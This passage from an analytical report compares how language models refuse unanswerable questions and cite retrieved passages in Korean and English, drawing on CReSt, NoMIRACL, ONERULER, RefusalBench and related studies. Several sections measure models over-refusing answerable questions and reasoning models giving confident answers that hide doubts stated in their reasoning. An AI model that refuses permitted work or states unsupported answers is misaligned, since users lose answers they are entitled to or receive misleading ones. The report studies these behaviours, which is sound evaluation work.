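For Llama in English, *f* = 0.2395 + 0.2396 + 0.3123 − 0.6506 = 0.1408, or 74 of the 526 answerable questions. In Korean, *f* = 0.1204 + 0.3499 + 0.0692 − 0.5196 = 0.0199, or 14 of 706.

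The calculation assumes that the published share of "wrong" answers includes refusals of answerable questions. This is very likely right, because the three published shares add up to 100% of the answerable questions, which leaves no other place for refusals, and GPT-4o's marking instructions list refusal as a type of error. The formula also gives very nearly a whole number of questions for all ten models in both languages, which would be unlikely if the assumption were wrong.

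A separate breakdown by difficulty, whose percentages fit only the English questions, provides another check. Applied to it, the formula gives 16 refusals of answerable simple questions and 58 of answerable complex ones for Llama, which again total 74. For GPT-4o it gives 17 and 49, which total 66, as in the main results. The other three models in the breakdown also match.

With both rates known, discrimination (*d′*) and the refusal threshold (*c*) follow from the formulas of signal detection theory.

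| Model and language | Unanswerable: refused | Answerable: refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 163 of 522 | 74 of 526 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Korean | 34 of 491 | 14 of 706 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 147 of 522 | 104 of 526 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 47 of 491 | 36 of 706 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o, English | 172 of 522 | 66 of 526 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
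| GPT-4o, Korean | 163 of 491 | 69 of 706 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini, English | 109 of 522 | 28 of 526 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| o4-mini, Korean | 113 of 491 | 22 of 706 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

On these figures, Llama was about equally poor at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones in the two languages, but its threshold more than doubled. Qwen2.5-7B follows the same pattern and distinguishes the questions even less well. In English it refused 28% of the questions it should have refused and 20% of those it should have answered, which is not far from refusing at random.

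For Llama, the 95% margin of sampling error on the difference in *d′* between the languages is about ±0.3, so a moderate advantage for either language would be hard to detect. The difference in *c* is 0.99, well outside its margin of about ±0.16. GPT-4o's small advantage in Korean is within its margin, and o4-mini's is about equal to its margin.

### The same model, tested twice in English

Khang and colleagues published a second English result for Llama, in a comparison of prompting methods. It uses the same method as the main results and has the same refusal accuracy, 31.23%, but its Unified Score is 0.384 instead of 0.325. With this score, the same formula gives 26 refusals out of 530 answerable questions, compared with 74 refusals in the main results. Llama's *d′* in English would then be 1.16, twice its Korean value.

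The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The percentages imply a slightly different number of answerable questions, which suggests a second run or a revised set, but four extra questions cannot account for 48 fewer refusals. Differences in hardware or software are an unlikely cause, since scores from a Korean testing toolkit varied by less than 0.003 across such set-ups (Lee, 2025, *Redefining Evaluation Standards*).

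Qwen2.5-32B also has two English results for refusal accuracy, 36.2% and 26.2%, so a ten-point difference between Korean and English could arise without any effect of language. The drops for Llama (24 points) and Qwen2.5-7B (19 points) are larger.

Llama's threshold for refusing is higher in Korean whichever English result is right, with *c* at 1.77 in Korean and either 0.78 or 1.07 in English. Whether its discrimination is equal in the two languages depends on which English result is used. If the second result is the better one, Llama refuses less readily in Korean and is also worse at distinguishing questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

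### Did Llama refuse less, or refuse in Korean?

If Llama refused in Korean, the program that looks for the English sentence would record the refusal as an attempted answer. Llama would then lose a mark for correctly refusing an unanswerable question, and would get 0 instead of −1 for refusing an answerable one.

This could produce much of the apparent change in threshold. Suppose Llama refused 31.2% of unanswerable questions and 14.1% of answerable ones in both languages, but used the English sentence for only 22% of its Korean refusals. The program would then record 34 refusals of unanswerable Korean questions, which matches the published number, and about 22 refusals of answerable ones, compared with the published 14. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation predicts 47 refusals of answerable questions, compared with the published 36.

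The uncounted refusals would most likely be among the wrong answers. The table below shows results for answerable questions, with recorded refusals separated from the other wrong answers. Each cell gives English first, then Korean.

| Model | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong, not recorded as a refusal | Recorded refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8% → 10.2% | 36.9% → 52.1% | 20.5% → 32.6% | 19.8% → 5.1% |
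| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.8% → 24.1% | 39.9% → 61.0% | 17.3% → 13.7% | 4.9% → 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.0% → 12.0% | 47.9% → 70.0% | 14.1% → 16.0% | 14.1% → 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% → 24.9% | 40.7% → 56.9% | 12.0% → 8.4% | 12.5% → 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 43.6% | 35.6% → 46.7% | 14.1% → 8.4% | 3.6% → 1.3% |
| o4-mini | 59.9% → 47.9% | 24.7% → 42.8% | 10.1% → 6.2% | 5.3% → 3.1% |

Of the ten models, only Llama and Qwen2.5-7B gave clearly more of these wrong answers in Korean than in English, and they are also the two whose recorded refusals fell sharply. Qwen2.5-7B's results fit well with some Korean refusals having been counted as wrong answers. If it refused as often in Korean as in English, about 104 refusals went uncounted, and removing them would leave a wrong-answer rate of 18%, close to the 21% in English.

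This explanation fits Llama poorly. Removing the roughly 85 uncounted refusals would leave it with only 4% wrong answers in Korean, compared with 14% in English, a far steeper drop than for any other model. Llama probably attempted more answers in Korean, even if it also phrased some refusals in its own words.

An ordinary explanation could also fit both models. A model that stops refusing attempts more questions it finds difficult and gets some of them wrong. Settling this would require the models' replies, but the public dataset contains only questions, documents and reference answers. Anyone who kept the replies could count how often the judge assigned the error type "AnswerRefusal" when the English sentence was missing.

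### More partial answers in Korean

All ten models gave fewer fully correct answers in Korean than in English, and more partially correct ones. The increase in partially correct answers ranged from 9 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model to 22 for Llama. The published share of wrong answers, which includes refusals, was also lower in Korean for every model.

The comparison between languages therefore depends heavily on how much credit partial answers get. With half a mark for each, o4-mini averages 0.72 on the English answerable questions and 0.69 on the Korean ones, before any penalty for refusals. English would lead by 12 points if partial answers earned nothing, and Korean would lead by 6 if they earned full marks. The same reversal occurs for every model in the test. Telling a housing office caller the 14-day deadline but not the fine is of some use, but whether it is half as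 useful as the full answer depends on the caller.

The test material could explain this difference. If Korean reference answers tend to contain more separate facts, a model has more chances to miss one and fewer chances to miss them all. Fewer Korean answers would then include all the facts or none of them, and more would include only some, which matches the results. The public dataset includes the reference answers, so counting the facts in a sample from each language would be an easy way to check.

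The Korean questions may also be less clear. CReSt's question-writing prompts for GPT-4o are in English and specify the output language. *KRETA* (2025), which tests how well models read Korean text in images, reports that English prompts of this kind consistently produced worse Korean questions and answers than Korean prompts did, but it gives no figures. CReSt's annotators corrected faulty questions but may have left some vague.

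Converting Korean document images into text may also cause trouble, since a misread digit in a table would corrupt the passage for every model. Upstage's own difficulty labels imply that 67% of the questions are complex in each language, so by those labels the proportion of complex questions is not the cause.

The judge, GPT-4o, could produce the same pattern if it assigned the middle label whenever it graded a Korean answer with less confidence. Its instructions allow this because they include "missing details" in the description of a partially correct answer and "missing essential details" in the description of a wrong one. Khang and colleagues do not compare GPT-4o's marks with human marks in either language. GPT-4o also generated the original questions and answers and is one of the models tested.

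Finally, the models may really give less complete answers in Korean. With the same questions and the same judge, the share of fully correct answers fell by only 3 points for GPT-4.1 and by 12 for o4-mini, so something about the models must matter as well. But ten models of very different ability all shifted in the same direction, which looks more like an effect of the material or the marking. Translating a few hundred of the Korean items into English and running them again would help to separate these explanations, since the facts and the number of parts in each answer would stay the same.

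### Citations

CReSt scores citations by precision and recall against the passages annotators marked. It combines the two into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Precision, English → Korean | Recall, English → Korean | F1, English → Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% → 35.2% | 55.5% → 54.4% | 47.8% → 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% → 46.9% | 36.6% → 56.2% | 34.5% → 51.1% |
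| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.6% → 61.7% | 78.3% → 75.7% | 72.6% → 68.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.9% → 32.5% | 46.2% → 55.0% | 37.0% → 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% → 53.2% | 57.3% → 74.9% | 50.8% → 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.8% → 66.2% | 84.9% → 92.7% | 75.4% → 77.2% |
| o4-mini | 77.8% → 75.5% | 80.9% → 83.0% | 79.3% → 79.1% |

Five of the ten models had a higher F1 in Korean and five in English, so English had no general advantage. The two best models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were within two points of each other, and their scores changed little between the languages. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Korean than in English, and Qwen2.5-14B scored almost 17 points higher.

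Some low scores probably reflect how the models formatted their citations. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a precision of 5.2% in English. Every answerable question has at least one supporting passage among the ten, so a model citing passages at random would be right at least 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B is therefore more likely to have left out the bracketed numbers, or written them in a form the program did not recognise, than to have chosen the wrong passages. A difference in formatting between languages might also explain the surprising gains of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B.

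Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Khang and colleagues do not say how they score an answerable question that a model refuses. If a refusal counts as a response with no citations, its recall is zero, and a model that refuses more in English will appear to cite worse in English. This could account for most of Llama's difference in recall, since its recall on the questions it did answer would be about 54% in English and 56% in Korean. The same adjustment changes little for GPT-4o, whose recall would be about 66% in English and 83% in Korean.

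A question that rests on one passage is also easier to cite completely than one that rests on four, but Upstage does not report the average number of supporting passages for each language. The annotators marked the exact phrases that support each answer, but the published scores use only whole passages, so a correct citation in CReSt can point the reader to several pages of text.

### Five ways of prompting, in English only

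In the main results, every model had to reason step by step before answering, a method called chain of thought. Khang and colleagues also tried four other methods on the English questions, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

With "direct answer", the model replies without writing its reasoning. "Chain of draft" limits each step of reasoning to five words. "Plan and solve" has the model write a plan before the solution. "Least to most" has it split the question into smaller ones and answer them in order. For the question about moving house, the first might be how long a citizen has to report the move, and the second what the fine for lateness is.

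The over-refusal rates, *d′* and *c* for GPT-4o again come from the published scores.

| Method | Unified Score | Refusal accuracy | Over-refusal rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.378 | 33.0% | 12.5% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Direct answer | 0.403 | 60.9% | 28.7% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Chain of draft | 0.368 | 41.4% | 18.3% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Plan and solve | 0.372 | 19.3% | 4.3% | 0.85 | 1.29 |
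| Least to most | 0.450 | 59.0% | 22.3% | 0.99 | 0.27 |

The prompt affected how readily GPT-4o refused much more than how well it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It seldom refused with the "plan and solve" prompt, but with "direct answer" it refused most unanswerable questions and more than a quarter of the answerable ones.

"Least to most" gave the highest Unified Score of any combination in the experiment, 0.450. It was also the best method for GPT-4o mini and Llama, but "chain of draft" was slightly better for Qwen2.5-32B. Khang and colleagues point out that CReSt's complex questions were assembled from simpler ones, so a method that breaks questions into simpler parts may do unusually well on this test. Real users' questions may not be as easy to break down.

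For Llama, dropping the written reasoning raised refusal accuracy from 31.2% to 74.9%, but it also raised the calculated over-refusal rate from 5% to 50%. Llama's threshold fell from 1.07 to −0.33, a larger change than that between English and Korean. A developer who sees Llama refuse too rarely in Korean therefore has good reason to try another prompt before concluding that the model cannot handle the language. Khang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is highly sensitive to the prompt, which they did not try to optimise.

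None of these alternatives was tested on the Korean questions. It is not known whether "least to most" would help as much in Korean, or whether a Korean version of the instructions would restore Llama's refusals.

### No published results for newer models

Nobody appears to have published CReSt scores for a model released after April 2025. Even Upstage has used other tests for its later models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which has Khang among its authors, covers Korean exams in law, medicine and finance as well as mathematics and instruction-following, but not CReSt. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, also omits CReSt from its Korean and English tests. The scores for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 are therefore the most recent available, and they are weak evidence of how current models' errors would be divided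 between the two languages.

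## How often do models answer when the passages do not contain the answer?

In English alone, published rates of answering when the passages lack the answer range from about 4%, for GPT-4o on RefusalBench's single-document test, to about 96%, for OpenAI's o3-mini on CReSt. The two tests use different models, passages and instructions, and any of these differences could affect the rate more than the choice between Korean and English.

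### NoMIRACL: is the answer there or not?

The first broad multilingual measurement used NoMIRACL, a dataset in 18 languages described in *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2024). Native speakers read up to ten Wikipedia passages for each question and marked the relevant ones. The questions were then split into two subsets, those with at least one relevant passage and those with none. Models were tested on up to 250 questions per language from each subset.

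The question and passages are in the language under test, but the instructions are always in English. The model only has to judge whether the passages contain the answer. For example, if the question is about the deadline for a move-in report and the passages cover identity cards and health insurance, the correct response is that the answer is missing. If one passage gives the deadline of 14 days, the correct response is that the answer is present, and the model does not have to state the deadline.

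The paper's "hallucination rate" is 100% minus refusal accuracy, and its "error rate" is the over-refusal rate. A "hallucination" here means that the model wrongly said the passages contain the answer, even if it invented no facts.

Here are the English and Korean results for two small open models from 2024, with *d′* and *c* calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and language | Answer missing, but model found one | Answer present, but model missed it | *d′* | *c* |
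|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, English | 19.2% | 41.6% | 1.08 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B, Korean | 31.6% | 35.6% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, English | 42.8% | 8.0% | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, Korean | 28.8% | 30.0% | 1.08 | −0.02 |

On unanswerable questions, Llama was less reliable in Korean than in English, while Mistral was more reliable. But Mistral also made many more needless refusals in Korean. When the passages contained the answer, it missed 30% of answers in Korean, compared with 8% in English.

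Both models were worse at telling the two kinds of question apart in Korean, where *d′* was lower by 0.23 for Llama and 0.50 for Mistral. With 250 questions per subset, the 95% margin of sampling error on these differences is about ±0.33 for Llama and ±0.36 for Mistral, so Llama's difference could be due to chance, but Mistral's probably is not.

Llama's threshold for refusing was higher in Korean than in English, while Mistral's was lower. Both differences are larger than their margins of error, about ±0.16 and ±0.18. Korean therefore does not consistently raise or lower the threshold across models, and a correction designed for one model could make another worse.

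Other models' errors were far less balanced. Llama 2 and Orca 2 reported an answer in more than 88% of the cases where there was none. The Mistral and Llama 3 families did so less often, but some missed up to 74.9% of the answers that were present. GPT-4 had the best balance of the two errors.

### Why Swahili and Yoruba looked safest

On the unanswerable questions, models made the fewest errors in Swahili and Yoruba, two languages with much less training text than English or Korean, probably because the wrong passages were easier to dismiss. The search can only return passages from a given Wikipedia edition, and a small edition has few articles close to any given question. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) lists about 7 million articles in English, 700,000 in Korean and 97,000 in Swahili. A search for a Kenyan footballer's birthplace might return ten passages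 about his rivals from the English edition, but passages about towns and rivers from the Swahili one.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in both languages a model wrongly answers 50% of unanswerable questions when the passages are close misses and 5% when they are clearly off topic. If close misses accompany 60% of the unanswerable questions in one language and 20% in the other, the model's overall rates are 32% and 14%, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from the passages.

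The same reasoning applies to the comparison between Korean and English. English Wikipedia is ten times as large as Korean Wikipedia, so the English half of NoMIRACL probably has more close misses. That would make the test harder in English, yet both models had a lower *d′* in Korean, so the true disadvantage in Korean may be larger than the measured one. But the answerable questions may also differ, for example in how many of the ten passages contain the answer, and this could bias the comparison in either direction.

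The comparison would be fairer if people rated how close each wrong passage comes to answering the question, or if the Korean items were translated into English.

### ONERULER: a number that may not be there

Kim and colleagues' test, ONERULER, which covers 26 languages including Korean, avoids the problem of uneven wrong passages by adding the facts to the text. Five of its seven tasks hide one or more sentences in the text of a book that each give a "special magic number" for a word, and the model has to find the number for the word in the question. In the missing-number task, the text contains magic numbers for four words but the question is about a fifth, so the correct answer is "none".

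The instructions allow models to answer "none" in all five tasks, even where the text always contains the number. In the simplest task, the text contains a single magic number. Adding the sentence that permits "none" lowered accuracy on this task by 32% in texts of 128,000 tokens (the units into which a model splits text), which is more than half the length of *Little Women*, the English book. Permission to refuse led to over-refusal, with models often answering "none" even though the number was always present.

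OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, made this mistake more than the other models. Across all five tasks at 128,000 tokens, it scored 67% in English and 92% in Polish. In CReSt, the same model hardly ever refused. The settings were different, but the results show that o3-mini does not consistently refuse too much or too little.

Longer texts also widened the gap between languages. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 11 points higher for the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than for the five with the smallest, and at 128,000 tokens it was 34 points higher. Korean is in neither group. A RAG system that gives its model ten passages is nearer the short end of this range, where all the models did well in most languages.

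At the two longest lengths, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Polish came first with an average of 88% and English came sixth with 83.9%. Chinese came fourth from the bottom with 62.1%, although there is plenty of Chinese text to train on. European languages took the top ten places, so Korean was eleventh at best. When Kim and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text instead of the same number of tokens, Korean was again towards the low end.

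### Korean text or Korean instructions?

Kim and colleagues also changed the language of the instructions while keeping the text the same. These averages cover all five number-finding tasks and all the models.

| Language of the text | Length in tokens | English instructions | Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,000 | 91% | 71% |
| Korean | 128,000 | 78% | 61% |

In ONERULER, Korean instructions lowered scores by 20 points with an English text and by 17 points with a Korean one. If the two longest lengths count equally in the 83.9% average for English, models scored about 77% on English text with English instructions at 128,000 tokens, almost the same as the 78% for Korean text with English instructions. Most of Korean's low score therefore seems to come from the instructions, not from the text the models had to search.

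However, the Korean text is a weak basis for comparison. The book, Yi Kwang-su's *A Boy's Sorrow*, has only 12,279 tokens by Kim and colleagues' count. Unless the Korean texts were much shorter than the others, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about ten copies of the book, and a planted sentence may stand out more among repeated passages. The comparison between Korean and English instructions avoids this problem because each pair uses the same text.

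The scores also combine tasks with and without an answer, so they don't show whether Korean instructions led to more false "none" answers, more invented numbers or more misreadings. Bad Korean is an unlikely cause because native speakers translated the instructions.

This matters for NoMIRACL and CReSt because both used English instructions for their Korean questions. A housing office that writes its instructions in Korean might get worse results than those in either test. The models in ONERULER date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison is worth repeating on the model the office uses, which would take only two versions of the instructions and a few hundred questions.

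### RefusalBench: harder traps, in English only

Muhamed and colleagues studied how models handle flaws in evidence that are harder to spot than a missing magic number. They took questions that leading models answered correctly, then used language models to introduce one of six kinds of flaw into the question or the passages. For example, a passage might lose the key fact, or two passages might contradict each other. In another kind, the question asks for a city's average income, but the passages give only two people's salaries.

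Each type of flaw has three strengths. The model should answer at the weakest, where a careful reader can still work out the answer, and refuse at the other two. Muhamed and colleagues used a set of models to check every altered item and kept only those that passed every model's check. The final test has 1,600 items based on single documents and 1,506 based on several.

The model has to refuse with a code for the reason, and a refusal counts as correct only if the code is right. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%.

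Some of the failures were refusals with the wrong code, so 47.4% does not mean that the model gave an unsupported answer more than half of the time. Models often chose "missing information" when the real problem was an ambiguity or a lack of detail. These refusals would still have protected a user from a wrong answer, although the explanation would not have helped them find the right document. CReSt and NoMIRACL would have counted the refusals as correct.

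On RefusalBench's single-document questions, GPT-4o missed few refusals but often refused when it should have answered, which gives a *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* of about −1.0. In the English half of CReSt, its *c* was 0.79. The same model therefore refused too much on one English test and too little on the other, and the difference of 1.8 is about three times the largest difference between Korean and English in NoMIRACL. One likely reason is that RefusalBench's instructions list the possible grounds for refusing. Another is that its "answerable" questions all contain a slight flaw, which could prompt a cautious model to refuse.

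In RefusalBench, models that answered less often when they should have refused also tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 on single documents. Much of the difference between models therefore comes from how readily they refuse. Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% refusal accuracy at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the larger versions were much better at answering questions.

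### Does reasoning help a model notice that the answer is missing?

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to notice that no passage gives the fine, but also more opportunity to justify an unsupported answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 English datasets. It measured abstention, which is broader than refusal because it includes asking for clarification, adding a caveat or answering only part of the question. Most of the questions do not come with retrieved passages, but one group is about a supplied text that lacks a necessary detail, which is close to the situation in RAG.

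To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama-3.3-70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which they had received extra training in. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

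The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. On incomplete maths problems, the models sometimes made up the missing number and gave a definite result. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards correct final answers and seldom includes questions that have no correct answer. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell during the stage that rewards answers a program can check. For questions about incomplete texts, it had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers.

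In other studies, reasoning does not always seem to damage a model's ability to recognise missing evidence, but it does not reliably improve it either. In RefusalBench, giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point. In CReSt, written reasoning mostly raised Llama's threshold for refusing, and the reasoning model o4-mini had one of the better *d′* values in both languages.

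A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) did help. When Kirichenko and colleagues used one to describe when a model should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, and the share of abstentions that were justified did not fall significantly. Over-refusal could still have increased, however. Suppose a model goes from refusing 50 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones to refusing 75 and 15. Five out of six refusals are justified both times, but 50% more answerable questions go unanswered.

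### Recognising a missing answer and saying so

A model may fail to refuse because it did not detect that information was missing, or because it detected the gap and answered anyway. The distinction matters for Korean because the two failures need different fixes. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) studied this distinction in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, using a parallel test in English, French and Greek with 313 maths problems and 1,102 altered versions that lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. The models they tested include Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which are newer than those in NoMIRACL and ONERULER.

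For each model, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether a problem is solvable. They compared the probe's prediction with what the model wrote. They told the model either to solve the problem step by step, or to do so with the option of declaring it unsolvable.

The probe worked slightly better in English than in Greek, and a single probe trained on all three languages worked about as well as separate ones. This suggests that the models represent a missing fact similarly in each language. The instructions mattered far more than the language. On unsolvable problems, Gemma 4's written verdict agreed with the probe 27% of the time in English and 29% in Greek under the plain instructions, compared with 76% and 79% when the instructions allowed "unsolvable".

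The probe may overstate what a model "knows", since it could be detecting traces of the alteration that the model does not use in its reasoning. The written verdicts do not depend on how the probe is interpreted. When allowed to declare a problem unsolvable, Gemma 4 and the two Qwen3 models identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek.

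Adapting a model to one language did not remove the problem. Krikri, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training in Greek, declared more problems unsolvable in Greek than in English, whether or not they were. A French version did the same in French. The extra training apparently lowered the threshold for calling a problem unsolvable in the target language. The study included no Korean and no retrieved passages, so it does not show how a Korean-adapted model would treat a set of housing rules. But if such a model refuses more unanswerable Korean questions, it may also refuse more answerable ones, and a developer would need to check those before calling the change an improvement.

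## Do models cite Korean documents as accurately as English ones?

When the question and all the passages are in one language, models cite Korean passages about as accurately as English ones. When an English question comes with English passages and a single Korean one, they cite the Korean one less accurately. The clearest evidence of this drop comes from an experiment in *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026).

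### One passage changes language

Ki and colleagues started with 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with an average of three or four English passages of about 77 words, which people had found through Bing. The experiment had four steps.

1. Google Translate turned every passage into Korean and seven other languages.
2. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short English report on each question from the English passages, with the number of one passage after each sentence.
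3. Three other models each picked the passage that best supported the sentence, and a separate program checked whether the cited passage implied it. A sentence stayed in the test if at least two of the models agreed with o3's citation and the program confirmed it. This left 792 pairs of a statement and a citation.
4. The model under test received the question, the passages and one statement followed by an opening bracket, and had to predict the number that comes next.

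In the example about moving house, the statement might be "A citizen must report a move within 14 days [", and the correct citation number is 3. The model is given passage 3 in English in one run and in Korean in another, while everything else stays in English.

To check the third step, six people rated how well the cited passages supported 60 of the statements. Statements that had passed the filter averaged 4.15 out of 5, while those that had failed it averaged 2.49.

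Let *cᵢ* be the correct number for statement *i*, and *ĉᵢ*(*ℓ*) the model's top prediction when the cited passage is in language *ℓ*. With *n* = 792 statements,

- accuracy: Acc(*ℓ*) = (number of statements with *ĉᵢ*(*ℓ*) = *cᵢ*) / *n*;
- gap: Δ(*ℓ*) = Acc(*ℓ*) − Acc(English).

In the table, a negative Δ means that the model cites the same passage less accurately in Korean than in English. The questions were always in English. The last column comes from an additional run in which all the passages were in Korean.

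| Model | All passages English | Only the cited passage Korean | Δ | All passages Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 61.7% | −5.7 | 62.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 62.6% | 49.7% | −12.9 | 55.7% |
| Aya23-8B | 60.0% | 42.2% | −17.8 | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 83.0% | 70.3% | −12.7 | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86.2% | 77.5% | −8.7 | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 69.2% | −16.7 | 75.9% |

All six models, from 2024 and 2025, did worse with the Korean passage, by 12.4 points on average, and none of the six drops is likely to be due to chance. The average drop was about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French and 24 for Swahili. Official support for Korean made no obvious difference. Meta does not list Korean as a supported language for either Llama model, yet the smaller Llama had the smallest drop, while Aya23, which does support Korean, had the largest.

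A lone Korean passage also stands out from the rest, which may account for about a third of the average drop in accuracy. When all the passages were in Korean (last column), the drop was 8 points instead of 12, but every model was still less accurate than in English.

### Position, format and actual use

The drop was largest when the cited passage was neither first nor last in the input. Most of the models were already least accurate there with English passages, and their accuracy fell further when the passage was in a foreign language. If passage 7, which gives the fine for late reports, were the only Korean passage among the ten, it would be in the part of the input where the drop was largest.

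Some of the wrong predictions could be formatting errors, such as a word where the number should be, so Ki and colleagues repeated the test with the models restricted to valid passage numbers. Accuracy was still 8 to 17 points lower for Korean than for English. However, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in English fell from 85.9% to 51.0% in this run. The restriction alone cannot explain this drop, because if the correct number was the model's top choice among all possible outputs, it must also be the top choice among the valid numbers. Something else must have changed, so the exact figures from this run deserve little weight.

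A model could rely on a Korean passage while citing an English one. To test this, Ki and colleagues removed sentences from the passages and estimated how much each sentence contributed to the model's statement. The most influential sentence came from the correct passage most often when that passage was in English. The models therefore seem to use non-English passages less, as well as citing them less often.

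In the main experiment, the models labelled sentences that o3 had written. In a smaller test, which did not include Korean, Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own reports from news articles in English and one other language. Its citations fully supported 34% of the sentences when all the articles were translated into English, compared with 28% when the Chinese ones stayed in Chinese and 23% when the Russian ones stayed in Russian.

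Real products can also give no citations at all. In mid-2026, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues asked three free AI search products questions about mental health (*Sources of Truth*, 2026). ChatGPT gave no sources in 7 of its 30 Japanese responses. The researchers did not test Korean either, and they counted citations without checking whether the sources supported the answers.

### When the question is in Korean

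Ki and colleagues then translated the questions into Korean and had o3 write Korean reports from the Korean passages. They tested the models on the new statements in four language combinations.

| Model | All passages Korean | Cited passage Korean, others English | Cited passage English, others Korean | All passages English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 67.7% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
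| Aya23-8B | 57.4% | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 85.8% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 86.7% | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.6% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% |

Ki and colleagues conclude that, in all eight languages, models favour passages in the language of the question. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited passage was in the same language as the question and the other passages were in English.

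The Korean results fit this conclusion only loosely, since only two of the six models followed the pattern. When the other passages were in English, putting the cited passage in Korean raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Aya23 and changed it by less than 3 points for the other four models. The large advantage for English disappeared, but the models showed no consistent advantage for Korean.

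The result is much clearer with questions and passages that were originally in Korean. Ki and colleagues took 100 Korean questions from MIRACL, a multilingual search dataset built on Wikipedia, and translated their passages into English. They changed only the language of the cited passage and kept the others in Korean. All six models cited the Korean version more accurately, by 6 to 19 points. Gemma-3-27B, for example, scored 75.6% with the Korean version and 65.3% with the English one.

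### Preference, mismatch or translation?

The Korean passage in the main experiment differs from the English one in three ways: it is in Korean, it is in a different language from the question and the statement, and it is a machine translation. Any of these could contribute to the drop that Ki and colleagues call a preference for English. Comparing the average results of three experiments helps to separate their effects.

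| Question and statement | Other passages | English version of the cited passage | Korean version of the cited passage | More accurate on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Original | Translation | English, by 12.4 points |
| Korean, from translated questions | English | Original | Translation | Korean, by 1.5 points |
| Korean, from native questions | Korean | Translation | Original | Korean, by 12.8 points |

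A preference for English doesn't explain these results on its own, because the English version doesn't do better with Korean questions. If *m* is the benefit of matching the question's language and *e* is the English version's benefit for any other reason, the top two rows give *m* + *e* = 12.4 and *m* − *e* = 1.5, so *m* is roughly 7 points and *e* roughly 5.5. This assumes that the two benefits simply add up and that the English and Korean statements are equally difficult, neither of which is certain.

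On this estimate, more than half of the drop comes from the mismatch between languages. One likely reason is that o3 wrote each statement from passages in the statement's own language. An English statement about a "move-in report" may repeat that phrase from the English passage, while the Korean passage uses 전입신고. A model can therefore find the English passage by matching words, even if it has no general preference for English.

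The other 5.5 points could come from a preference for English or from the translation. Ki and colleagues doubt that translation is responsible, because models did not cite the better Korean translations more accurately than the worse ones. A program scored the quality of each translation, and for Korean the correlation between these scores and citation accuracy was between −0.07 and 0. But this compares translations only with one another, so it would not detect a disadvantage they all share.

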